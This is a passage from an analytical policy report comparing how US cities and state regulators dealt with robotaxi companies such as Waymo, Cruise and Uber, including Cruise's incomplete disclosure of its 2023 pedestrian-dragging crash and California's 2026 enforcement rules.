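In the European Union, member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the platform work directive of 2024 into national law. When the facts show that a platform controls the work, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also explain their automated systems to workers, and a human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Each country defines the evidence of control in its own law, so platforms may face easier cases in some countries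 than in others. Thelen's comparison also suggests that the presumption may cause less conflict in Sweden, where most social benefits do not depend on employment status, than in countries where that status determines who pays for a driver's pension.

### Why the famous cases are mostly fights

Process tracing can establish that something happened in one city, but not how common it is. For example, the London case shows that refusing a licence can speed up a company's reforms, but leaves open how many companies would instead have sued indefinitely, lobbied the national government or left.

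The best-known cases also make conflict look more common than it is. Lawsuits produce witness statements and judgments, and petitions attract journalists, while a phone call that solves a problem may leave no public record. Suppose 20 of 100 cities have an open fight with a company, and researchers write about half of those cities but only 5 per cent of the rest. They will publish 10 cases with a fight and 4 without, so about 71 per cent of the published cases will involve a fight, compared with 20 per cent of all the cities.

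The same distortion occurs within a case. The London court files describe the disputes of 2017 to 2020 in detail but contain much less about Uber's routine dealings with TfL after 2012. The parties also wrote many of these documents to win in court. Uber's 2018 apology may have reflected a change in attitude, but it also helped the company's legal case, so its later conduct is better evidence of whether its attitude changed.

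Researchers could reduce this bias by drawing cities at random from a list of launches before looking at how relations turned out. They would need to ask officials and companies for meeting notes and correspondence in every city, including those with no newspaper coverage.

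## Robotaxi companies compared across cities

Following one company across cities, including those where little happened, is one way to avoid studying only the famous fights. Waymo suits this comparison because it uses similar cars everywhere and usually introduces them in the same stages. Employees first drive the cars to map the streets, then sit behind the wheel while the software drives, and leave the car once the law allows it.

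Comparing Waymo across cities holds the company only roughly constant. In late 2025 it operated in five cities and planned to enter 19 more, according to Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout*. It had started mostly in states whose governments were willing to permit driverless service, while at least half a dozen of the new markets had legal or political obstacles. The cities with these obstacles therefore faced a larger company, and their drivers had more reason to fear for their jobs.

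The table compares seven places that dealt with Waymo and adds Pittsburgh, where Uber tested its own cars.

| City | Legal power over a launch | Organised opposition | Early contact | Most recent relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix and Chandler | Little; the state welcomed testing from 2015 | Little | The governor invited Waymo; the airport admitted its cars in stages | Cooperative |
| San Francisco | Little; state agencies issue the permits | City departments and some Teamsters | Over a year of restricted service before the 2023 vote | Adversarial in 2023; the city still seeks stricter state and federal rules |
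| New York | Tests need a city permit and a state one | Taxi drivers and transit workers | State lobbying since 2019; supervised tests from August 2025 | Permits lapsed in March 2026, without a lawsuit |
| Boston | Uncertain; Waymo says the state must act first | Teamsters, app drivers and other unions | Mapping in 2025, before any community process | Hostile hearings |
| Washington | The council can allow or refuse service | Unions | Supervised tests and long negotiations | A committee rejected the bill in November 2026 |
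| Minneapolis | Unclear; state law has no specific rules | App drivers | Lobbyists and supervised tests | The mayor's veto of a restrictive ordinance stood in October 2026 |
| Detroit | Little; state law is permissive | Little visible by spring 2026 | Several meetings before launch | Cordial, but before public service |
| Pittsburgh (Uber) | Little | Little at first | The mayor welcomed the launch in 2016 | Strained by 2017 |

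### Phoenix and San Francisco before October 2023

In 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to help companies test automated vehicles on public roads. He also invited Waymo to work with legislators and trade associations on industry-friendly rules, according to Governing's *Making Way for Robotaxis* (2026). The regional transit authority later had Waymo provide rides connecting to the authority's services.

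For *Observations from Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Phoenix*, Montilla (2019) watched traffic in the suburb of Chandler, analysed Twitter posts and interviewed experts. He found that autonomous cars were common and popular there, and that the companies did much of the planning for them. A city that leaves the planning to a company has few occasions to disagree with it, so good relations in Chandler are only modest evidence that Waymo was a good partner.

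Phoenix's airport is a better test, because the official in charge of operations did not want robotaxis there. Waymo's cars started on the outskirts of the airport in 2023 with human drivers, then drove themselves with an employee aboard, and only later entered the main traffic without one. By early 2026 they were making more than a thousand pickups and drop-offs a day. The official told Governing that there had been only a couple of very minor incidents, that the company had quickly corrected their causes, and that he now trusted the cars more than his own driving. This is one man's account, but he changed his mind after watching the cars and seeing faults fixed, as the information-sharing explanation predicts.

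San Francisco had no such control over where and when the cars arrived. In May 2023 its Board of Supervisors unanimously refused Waymo a 44-space car park on land the company already owned. A retired Teamster had appealed against the permit because he feared Waymo would later use the site for automated deliveries, although the company said it was only for employees' cars. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* attributes the vote to the supervisors' frustration at how little authority state law gave them over robotaxis. If so, they used their power over the permit to object to robotaxis in general.

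That August the California Public Utilities Commission, a state agency, voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and its rival Cruise carry paying passengers at any hour throughout the city. GCN, a trade publication for government, reported that the mayor, several supervisors and the city's transport agency opposed the decision. The fire chief said driverless cars had interfered with her crews at least 55 times since January, for example by running over hoses or blocking fire engines. City agencies had also recorded nearly 600 unexpected stops in a year, some lasting several hours.

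Much of the dispute was about evidence. City officials complained that the companies did not share data on how their cars performed. One commissioner, a former lawyer for Cruise, dismissed the fire chief's figures as anecdotal but acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. The companies' logs could have settled how often cars stopped and for how long, but not who should decide how many stops were acceptable.

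The state controlled the launch in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so a lack of city power cannot explain why the companies got along better with one city than the other. San Francisco's streets are dense and hilly, and a stalled car there probably blocks more people. Its agencies may also have looked harder for problems. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need counts of stops and fire crew complaints in Phoenix made the same way as San Francisco's.

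San Francisco's figures also cover more than one company. Ten or more Cruise cars stalled outside a music festival days after the vote, and a Cruise crash that October changed the dispute. City departments led the opposition in 2023, while some local labour leaders supported the expansion because of the jobs it might bring. In the later disputes, drivers and their unions were much more prominent.

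### New York's collision-free trial

To test automated vehicles in New York City, a company needs a permit from the state's motor vehicle department and another from the city. The city charges $5,000 a year for its permit. Carrying passengers for hire also requires a licence from the Taxi and Limousine Commission, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. When the city opened its permit programme in 2024, it required a trained driver behind the wheel at all times.

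Waymo received permission for eight cars in August 2025 and tested them in Manhattan below 112th Street and in Downtown Brooklyn. City officials reported no collisions by the end of March 2026. The permits expired, although Vital City, a New York policy journal, called the pilot successful and wrote that it might have been expected to lead to a larger one.

The lack of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of the eight cars drove 100 miles a day for 210 days, they would have covered 168,000 miles in all. If ordinary drivers on those streets have four collisions per million miles, they would average about 0.7 collisions over that distance and have a 51 per cent chance of having none. These numbers are only illustrative, but officials could not have learned much about a large driverless fleet from a small trial with a specialist in every car. They could reasonably have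 wanted more evidence, although they could have gathered it only by letting the tests continue.

The mayor's politics are another possible explanation. Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, had gone on hunger strike with taxi drivers to win relief from their medallion debts, and drivers had campaigned for him (City & State, 2025). The Transport Workers Union praised him in its newsletter for standing up for workers by refusing to renew the city permit. But Waymo's state permit had expired the same week, and its renewal depended on the state budget (West Side Spirit, *Waymo's Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*), so a more sympathetic mayor could not have restarted the tests alone.

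Opposition also stopped a plan that excluded New York City. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed commercial pilots in the rest of the state, but she withdrew the proposal on 19 February. Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) quoted her spokesperson as saying that talks with stakeholders, including legislators, had shown there was not enough support. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says 'Way-No' to Driverless Cabs* (2026) reported that lawmakers and labour had opposed the plan and that an Uber-linked drivers' group welcomed the reversal.

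Waymo has spent at least $1.8 million on lobbying in New York since 2019, according to state records cited in The Next Web's *New York City has defeated Waymo*. That is roughly $260,000 a year over seven years, a small amount for a company that raised $16 billion in February 2026. The spending shows that Waymo was in contact with officials for years without securing approval, but it is a poor measure of early engagement because it does not show whether Waymo offered to change its plans.

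Waymo said it was disappointed and would keep working with the legislature. Unlike Uber in many cities, it did not launch without permission, even though its policy chief, Justin Kintz, had led Uber's policy team during Uber's early growth. This fits the earlier argument that defying regulators suits ride-hailing better than robotaxis, whoever runs the company.

### Boston in 2016 and 2025

Boston has dealt with two self-driving companies, nuTonomy and Waymo, with very different results. In 2016 nuTonomy, a start-up, wanted to test its cars there. Matthew Wansley, then its general counsel, told Understanding AI that everything had worked well and that he had a high opinion of the city and state governments, which were trying to understand the technology. As the company's lawyer, he was not a neutral witness.

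In July 2025, while employees were still driving Waymo's cars to map the streets, the city council questioned the company for four hours. One councillor objected that Waymo had begun mapping without a community process and said the Teamsters felt blindsided. The next day another councillor announced a proposal to require a human safety operator in every automated vehicle.

The proposed ordinance would ban commercial service until the city had studied its effects, including on drivers' jobs. Reason (2025) reported that an advisory committee with seats for four labour organisations would then recommend whether to allow the cars. Any permit would still require a human operator, so the ordinance as drafted would not allow driverless service whatever the study found.

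By the next hearing, in October, unions had formed a coalition called Labor United Against Waymo. *'Attack on our way of life'* (Cristantiello, 2025) describes a council chamber full of drivers, but Waymo also brought allies. Two organisations for blind people said the cars would help people whom human drivers often refuse, and the state branch of Mothers Against Drunk Driving hoped they would save lives. The council did not vote on the ordinance that week. Unions were still campaigning a year later, when several groups testified in neighbouring Cambridge (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

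The two Boston episodes come closer than most comparisons to isolating the effect of organised labour, because the streets and winters were the same. Understanding AI attributes nuTonomy's easier reception to a fleet too small to attract activists, which left policy to officials who mainly cared about safety. But by 2025 Waymo was running paid services elsewhere, which made the threat to jobs more believable, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of unions from the effect of that threat.

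Boston is also evidence against the idea that conflict follows harm. Opposition began before Waymo had announced a launch there, and councillors spoke mainly about lost work. But they could have read about blocked fire engines in San Francisco, and drivers who expect to lose their jobs see that as harm too.

Earlier meetings might have resolved the complaint about mapping, but they would probably have done little to satisfy councillors who opposed replacing drivers at all. Waymo may also have had less reason to bargain with the city because, as the company says, Massachusetts must first legalise fully driverless cars.

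### How Washington's bargain failed

Washington has no state government above it, although Congress can overturn its laws. Its council could therefore decide whether to allow robotaxis, and Waymo negotiated with the council in more detail than with any other city government described here.

The first delay came from information the city had failed to provide. The law that allowed testing also required the transport department to recommend how to deploy automated vehicles safely. Charles Allen, who chaired the council's transport committee, refused to advance a bill until the department published its overdue safety study, according to Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025). By then, Waymo had been testing in the city for over a year.

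Allen's 2026 bill offered something to most of the groups involved. Companies would get a route to commercial service, though not before 2028. Drivers and the Metro would share the revenue from the 15-cent mileage fee. Allen also told colleagues that clarifying who was legally responsible for the cars would let people in lawsuits avoid long disputes over product liability.

Waymo seemed more concerned about the bill's 200-vehicle cap than about the fee. Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* reported that the company supported Allen's aim of paying for workers' transition to other jobs and expected talks to continue before a vote in the autumn.

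The cap also limited what the city could offer drivers. If 200 cars each drove 200 miles a day, the fee would raise $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year. If half of that money went to drivers and the cars displaced 500 of them, each would get about $2,200 a year. These assumptions are illustrative, but a driver could reasonably prefer keeping the job to receiving that payment. A higher cap would raise more money but put more drivers out of work.

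In October Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, opposed passing the bill that year. She cited a jobs crisis and the displacement she expected from AI (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*, a local blog post). On 12 November Allen's own committee voted the bill down (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

The order of events fits a political explanation. In the summer, Axios had predicted that unions would be stronger if Lewis George became mayor. The vote alone does not show each member's reasons, and some may have found the safety evidence unconvincing.

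Washington is the clearest case of early talks that could have changed the terms of a launch but did not lead to one. Waymo and the city bargained in good faith but failed to agree, so their relationship was not adversarial. Waymo kept a human at the wheel as the law required, and the council heard the company's objections before it refused.

### Minneapolis and St Paul

It was unclear whether Minneapolis had the power to regulate robotaxis. Minnesota had no specific rules on driverless cars. Legislators from both parties wanted statewide rules in spring 2026, but disagreements over safety and the economy stopped them from passing any, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

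The Minneapolis city council then wrote its own rules. From October 2027, every automated ride-hailing vehicle would have needed a human monitor with a driving licence, paid at least the minimum wage, and the companies would have needed a city licence. Council members defended the rule partly on safety grounds, but also said openly that it would protect ride-hailing jobs. It would have removed much of the saving from a car that needs no driver, and Waymo called it a de facto ban in MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026).

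The Minneapolis City Council passed the ordinance, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. Overriding the veto required nine votes, but on 15 October seven members voted for the override and five against. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reported that the supporters said they would try again. The company had still not begun carrying passengers.

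Frey's spokesperson had called the ordinance "bait" for the state to preempt the city. Frey had reason to worry, since the legislature had taken away the city's power over drivers' pay in 2024 after a similar fight. In the game described earlier, a company has more reason to fight when conflict makes preemption more likely. Frey concluded that the city should avoid the conflict for the same reason.

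St Paul, across the river from Minneapolis, faced the same company and the same gap in state law. In the same week, its council asked the planning commission to study automated vehicles and suggest rules on safety, data sharing and worker protections, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026). State law and Waymo's general conduct can't easily explain why St Paul started with a study and Minneapolis with a restriction, so the difference probably lies in the councils themselves. St Paul's study could still lead to equally strict rules.

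### Detroit's talks and Uber's 2016 launches

In spring 2026 Waymo was testing in Detroit with specialists at the wheel and planned to remove them later in the year. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had met city and state officials "multiple times" (*Waymo's Detroit rollout raises oversight questions*). The city's mobility office, which had run automated vehicle pilots of its own, saw "great promise" in the technology.

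These meetings are the kind of early contact that advocates of engagement recommend, but it is too soon to call them a success. They covered the service's safety and accessibility benefits, and there is no public sign that they changed Waymo's plans. Officials had little power to demand changes, because Michigan's permissive law leaves nobody fully in charge. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles, asked who would move a stopped car in an emergency and with what equipment. Detroit would learn more about its relationship with Waymo from the first such incident than from these meetings.

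Pittsburgh's early support for Uber soon weakened. Mayor Bill Peduto backed the company when it began offering rides there in self-driving cars, with employees at the wheel, in September 2016. By the following year, Uber had damaged its local relationships by failing to provide data from its experiments, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *Congress Poised to Let Autonomous Car Companies Run Wild in Cities*. City officials also felt that Uber had given them little in return for their help.

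The Pittsburgh case supports the information-sharing explanation more than the early engagement one. Uber and the city were on good terms before the launch, but the relationship deteriorated when the company did not deliver what officials expected. Early contact might still have helped if the city had required specific data in return for its support. Uber's reputation was also getting worse across the country in 2017, which complicates the case.

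Uber took the opposite approach in San Francisco, where in December 2016 it put self-driving cars on the streets without a state testing permit, arguing that cars with an employee at the wheel did not need one. A video showed one of the cars running a red light, and within about a week the state forced them off the road. Uber moved them to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them. In 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

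In the earlier calculation of when to launch first, a company loses less by defying a regulator if a second state will take its cars. Uber lost access to San Francisco but could keep testing in Arizona. Arizona's welcome may therefore have weakened California's position, even though California's regulator acted quickly.

In San Francisco, Waymo had the California permit that Uber lacked. Waymo kept its permission to test and eventually won permission to charge for rides. Following the rules preserved its relationship with the state agencies that issued permits, but San Francisco's leaders, who wanted more influence and data, still opposed the company in 2023.

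### Which causes the cases can separate

The next table sorts the cases by two of the most likely causes. San Francisco is hard to place because some labour leaders there supported robotaxis.

| | Drivers' organisations weak or not mobilised | Drivers' organisations mobilised |
|---|---|---|
| City could do little to stop the cars | Phoenix, Detroit, Pittsburgh in 2016 | San Francisco in 2023, in part |
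| Companies needed new permission, or the law was unclear | Boston in 2016 | New York, Washington, Minneapolis, Boston in 2025 |

A city's legal power over robotaxis affects whom a company tries to persuade. Waymo bargained with the council in Washington, lobbied state officials in New York, and relied on state agencies in California. Legal power also affects whether local opponents can stop a launch. Robotaxis launched in San Francisco despite strong objections from the city's leaders, while Washington's council committee could block a launch by voting no. Legal power explains much less about whether officials welcome the cars, since Phoenix and San Francisco had similarly little of it but responded differently.

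Opposition from organised drivers is the best available explanation for the recent refusals. Drivers' groups were active in all four places in the lower right of the table, and politicians in Boston and Minneapolis said they wanted to protect jobs. But unions may put more effort into places where a vote can still stop the cars. If so, the legal power to block the cars is partly what creates the opposition, and counting protests would overstate labour's independent effect on the outcome.

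Detroit is weak evidence that a city with strong unions can get on well with Waymo. Its best-known unions represent people who build cars, whose interests differ from those of people who drive for a living. The lack of conflict may also be because nobody there could yet hail a driverless Waymo.

The effect of street conditions is even harder to isolate, because New York, Boston and Minneapolis have both snow and strong drivers' groups, while Phoenix is warm and has roads built for cars. A paramedic in Boston raised a fair safety concern about winter driving. Talks in Detroit were friendly despite its cold winters, which suggests that weather alone does not cause conflict, but they took place before the service had operated through a winter without drivers.

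State politics overlap with all of these causes. Republican-led states such as Arizona and Texas, which also tend to have weaker unions, have generally welcomed robotaxis. California is a partial exception, because Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, twice vetoed Teamsters-backed bills that would have required drivers in heavy automated trucks, and his administration consistently supported robotaxis. New York Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, tried to allow them but gave up. A governor's party therefore does not decide the outcome, although it may affect how much opposition the governor faces.

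Waymo's planned expansion could allow better comparisons if researchers record union activity, officials' opinions and the content of early meetings before each launch. In late 2025 it announced plans for Baltimore, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and St Louis. Pittsburgh would be especially useful because the city has already seen how another company behaved after being warmly welcomed.

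## How crashes and failures changed relations with regulators

Comparing one regulator before and after a crash avoids many of the differences between cities, because laws, streets and unions hardly change in a few weeks. It is harder to tell whether the regulator reacted to the harm or to how the company reported it. Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars in California in October 2023 after its report of a crash left out the worst part, but other companies lost permission to operate although nobody accused them of hiding anything. The Cruise case is therefore only weak evidence that concealment damages a relationship with a regulator more than harm does.

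Most of the regulators in these cases are state agencies, because they hold the permits.

### What Cruise told officials

In August 2023, days after the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Cruise's expansion, the company's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether automated cars may use the roads, could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

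At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

The fullest account of the next day comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC.

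Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the other driver. Cruise had a short video that proved them wrong, and its executives spent much of the night trying to correct the story. At 3:45 am an engineer used the company's chat system to tell colleagues about the dragging. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise's first meeting with officials that morning.

Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. Poor internet connections spoiled this plan at the mayor's office and two of the agencies in the table.

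| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they had or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal safety regulator | The part with the dragging did not play, and Cruise did not mention it | Later the same day |
| DMV | People disagree about which video Cruise played; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
| CPUC | Cruise phoned an analyst and did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
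| City transport agency, police and fire department | The video played properly several times, and Cruise answered questions about the dragging | At the meeting |

Cruise's government affairs staff saw the city transport agency as a frequent public adversary and worried that it would leak the video. Yet the agency's officials, whom Cruise trusted least, got the fullest account, mainly because the connection worked. The DMV, which unlike the city agency could withdraw Cruise's permits, learned about the dragging from another government agency. Disclosure in this case was not a sign of good relations, so researchers should be careful about using it as one.

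On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras. Cruise prepared a longer video with only six views, leaving out the angles that showed the dragging most clearly, and played it to officials on 13 October. The officials insisted on the 45-second version, which Cruise uploaded that day. Three days later, DMV and Highway Patrol officials accused the company of misleading them. A Cruise executive spoke to a patrol official that evening and told colleagues she believed she had repaired the relationship. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

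### Two reasons for one suspension

The DMV gave two grounds in its order. It doubted that Cruise's driverless cars could respond safely to an incident involving a pedestrian, and it said Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge their safety. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the technical cause, show that it had tested a fix, and explain why it had not shared complete footage from the start.

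The order of events does not show whether the DMV suspended Cruise's permits because the car was dangerous, because Cruise failed to disclose the dragging, or both. The DMV took no formal action in the first days, when it knew only that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, and became hostile after learning about the dragging. But officials then learned both that the car was more dangerous than they had thought and that Cruise had not told them. They might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October.

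There is some direct evidence that the omission mattered. The patrol official said his colleagues felt "punked". On 23 October a contact in the governor's office told Cruise's political consultant that the DMV was angry because it did not believe it had seen the full video. Until that month, the DMV had been discussing an expansion of Cruise's fleet.

It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It reasoned that Cruise was unlikely to have sent the video to NHTSA on the same day if it had been hiding the dragging from the DMV. However, interviewees recalled a Cruise employee saying after the DMV meeting that they had been lucky or had dodged a bullet.

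Cruise and GM chose and paid these investigators, much as factories chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old system. The report's harsh criticism of Cruise's management makes it more believable, although many of the managers had already left. The finding about intent was more valuable to the clients and deserves more doubt. The investigators did not interview any regulators, and a forensic check could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) also pointed out that the report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions.

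In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This makes a purely innocent explanation harder to accept, but it does not prove that Quinn Emanuel was wrong, because companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial.

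### The fines and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

The government fined Cruise for its reporting of the crash, not for the crash itself. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports. The criminal settlement added a $500,000 fine, and in return prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Cruise met the settlement's conditions for three years. They gave the company credit for its internal investigation and for providing facts they could not otherwise have obtained.

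The CPUC imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days, after Cruise had first offered $75,000 (Claims Journal, 2024). The daily count shows that a company and a regulator can understand disclosure very differently. CPUC staff had requested information on 5 October and given Cruise 14 days to reply. Cruise replied on the last day, as it usually did, and included the full video, but its written account did not mention the dragging. Although Cruise had met the deadline, the CPUC treated the whole period as withholding.

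The CPUC analyst and the Cruise employee who phoned her also disagreed about whether he had offered to show her the video. He recalled offering, but she said in a sworn declaration published by the CPUC (2023) that he had not. Cruise's internal messages from before the dispute support his account, but a written summary sent on 3 October would have prevented much of the disagreement.

These three penalties for poor reporting total about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman nearly four times as much, $8 million according to SFist (2024). Losing its driverless permits probably mattered more to Cruise than either payment, and that loss resulted from both the injury and the poor reporting.

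Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise was already losing more than a billion dollars a year before the crash. The suspension delayed any return on that spending, but a company with lower costs or a more patient owner might have survived.

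### California's repair of April 2026

The Cruise case exposed two weaknesses in California's regulation. The DMV had no enforcement option between informal persuasion and taking away a permit, and it often depended on companies or the news to learn what had gone wrong. A 2024 state law and DMV rules adopted on 28 April 2026 partly address both weaknesses. Legislators passed the 2024 law in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials.

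The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, hours, area or types of road, or require a person in the car under certain conditions. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that shows how it has fixed the fault. These powers give the DMV the mid-level sanctions that were missing from its enforcement pyramid. It can now order the kind of fleet cut that Cruise accepted voluntarily in August 2023.

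In September 2025, police in San Bruno watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*). Police can now cite the company when its car breaks a traffic law, but these citations, called notices of noncompliance, carry no set penalty. Officers leave the notice in the car, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so it may depend on the company to report its own violation, the same weakness that caused trouble in October 2023.

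Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company. He thought officials' use of the record of violations mattered more. The DMV could use repeated notices as grounds for a restriction, but according to the Assembly briefing, it was unclear what action, if any, would follow a notice.

Local officials gained a more direct power, but only in emergencies. They can declare a temporary exclusion zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that violates the zone risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

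Companies must also answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why this rule was needed. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and the city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. They were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

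The rules also require companies to report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, for how long, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV had previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news. Crash reports are now compulsory for commercial services as well as tests, but companies file them in the federal format. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, even though that format included a description of what happened after the crash. The new requirement would have given the DMV the same incomplete account.

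### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo's experience with the DMV is the best available comparison with Cruise, because the agency and its director were the same. Relations began well, and in November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public that same month. It kept its permits after the power cut a month later.

On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which a passenger said his car had gone through cones, swerved around trucks and driven away from police. Waymo paused its freeway rides and filed a federal recall report in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It updated its software and began returning to the freeways on 29 July. The CPUC approved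 a separate Waymo filing on 14 August, so the incidents had not stopped the company's dealings with the state.

The fix did not work. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, for both tests and paid rides. A DMV spokesperson called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

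Under the restriction, Waymo could still drive on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. The company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California did not require this, but Waymo had its own reasons. The same software fault could have caused a crash in Phoenix, and that would have made it harder to persuade the DMV that the problem was under control.

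Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before driverless freeway service resumes in California. The DMV had set no timetable by 18 November. Since Waymo had already recalled its cars and fixed the software once, the DMV will probably want evidence from testing as well as another assurance.

Waymo emphasised that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV considered them a pattern. Both descriptions could fit the same data. If, hypothetically, Waymo's cars had driven 6 million freeway miles, met 3,000 closures and wrongly entered 15 of them, they would have made one wrong entry per 400,000 miles, but also one per 200 closures. A passenger might find the first rate reassuring, while a construction worker would care about the second.

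The DMV did not cite concealment when it explained the restriction. Waymo had reported a fault, paused and tried to fix it, but still lost part of its permission to operate. Disclosure may have helped keep the restriction narrow, but the new rules are an equally good explanation, because in 2023 the DMV had no formal power to bar Cruise only from freeways.

### Pony.ai and Uber also lost permission

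An earlier case shows how blunt the DMV's old powers were. In October 2021 a driverless test car belonging to Pony.ai, a Chinese-American company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Small rounding errors had shut down its software, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the permit soon after learning of the crash, and Pony.ai corrected the code. By late 2022 the company could test again, but only with a safety driver.

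When an agency has only one sanction, its use of that sanction is a poor measure of how angry it is. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars injured a woman and the company left the worst part out of its account. It also suspended Pony.ai's permit after a car hit a sign, though nothing suggested that the company had hidden anything. Even their recoveries differed less than they seem to, because Cruise could still test with safety drivers throughout its suspension.

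Arizona's response to Uber is stronger evidence that harm alone can end a relationship. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and could not predict her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. The operator, who was supposed to take over, had been watching a television show on her phone.

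Police released footage from the car within days. Governor Doug Ducey, who had welcomed Uber to the state, called the footage "disturbing and alarming" and suspended the company's tests eight days after the crash. He did not accuse Uber of hiding evidence. Uber closed its Arizona testing operation that May and did not reopen it.

Ducey let Waymo continue testing in Arizona, and the company launched a paid service near Phoenix that December. The death therefore changed the state's relationship with Uber much more than it changed state policy. Investigators found that Arizona's weak oversight had contributed to the crash. By punishing only Uber, the state avoided deciding what it should have asked every company before allowing tests.

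### Repeated faults in Austin and a stalled fleet in Wuhan

Austin's dispute with Waymo began with evidence the company did not control. In autumn 2025, cameras on the school district's buses recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing buses stopped for children. Waymo updated its software, but the cameras recorded more violations. The district asked the company to stop operating near schools while buses were loading and unloading, and Waymo declined. It issued a software recall in December, but violations continued into January 2026, when federal crash investigators opened an inquiry.

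The relationship worsened because the fault kept recurring and Waymo would not pause in the meantime, although no child was hurt and the two sides mostly agreed on what the videos showed. In March 2026, one of Waymo's cars also blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting downtown. Texas law gave Austin no power to restrict the service, so the lack of a local ban does not mean officials were satisfied.

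Waymo had reason to prefer a software update to a pause, because a successful update would protect children throughout the day and in every city, rather than only during school runs in Austin. But that reasoning depended on the update working, and the first one failed. If Waymo had then paused temporarily, it would have lost a few hours of service a day and might have earned considerable goodwill.

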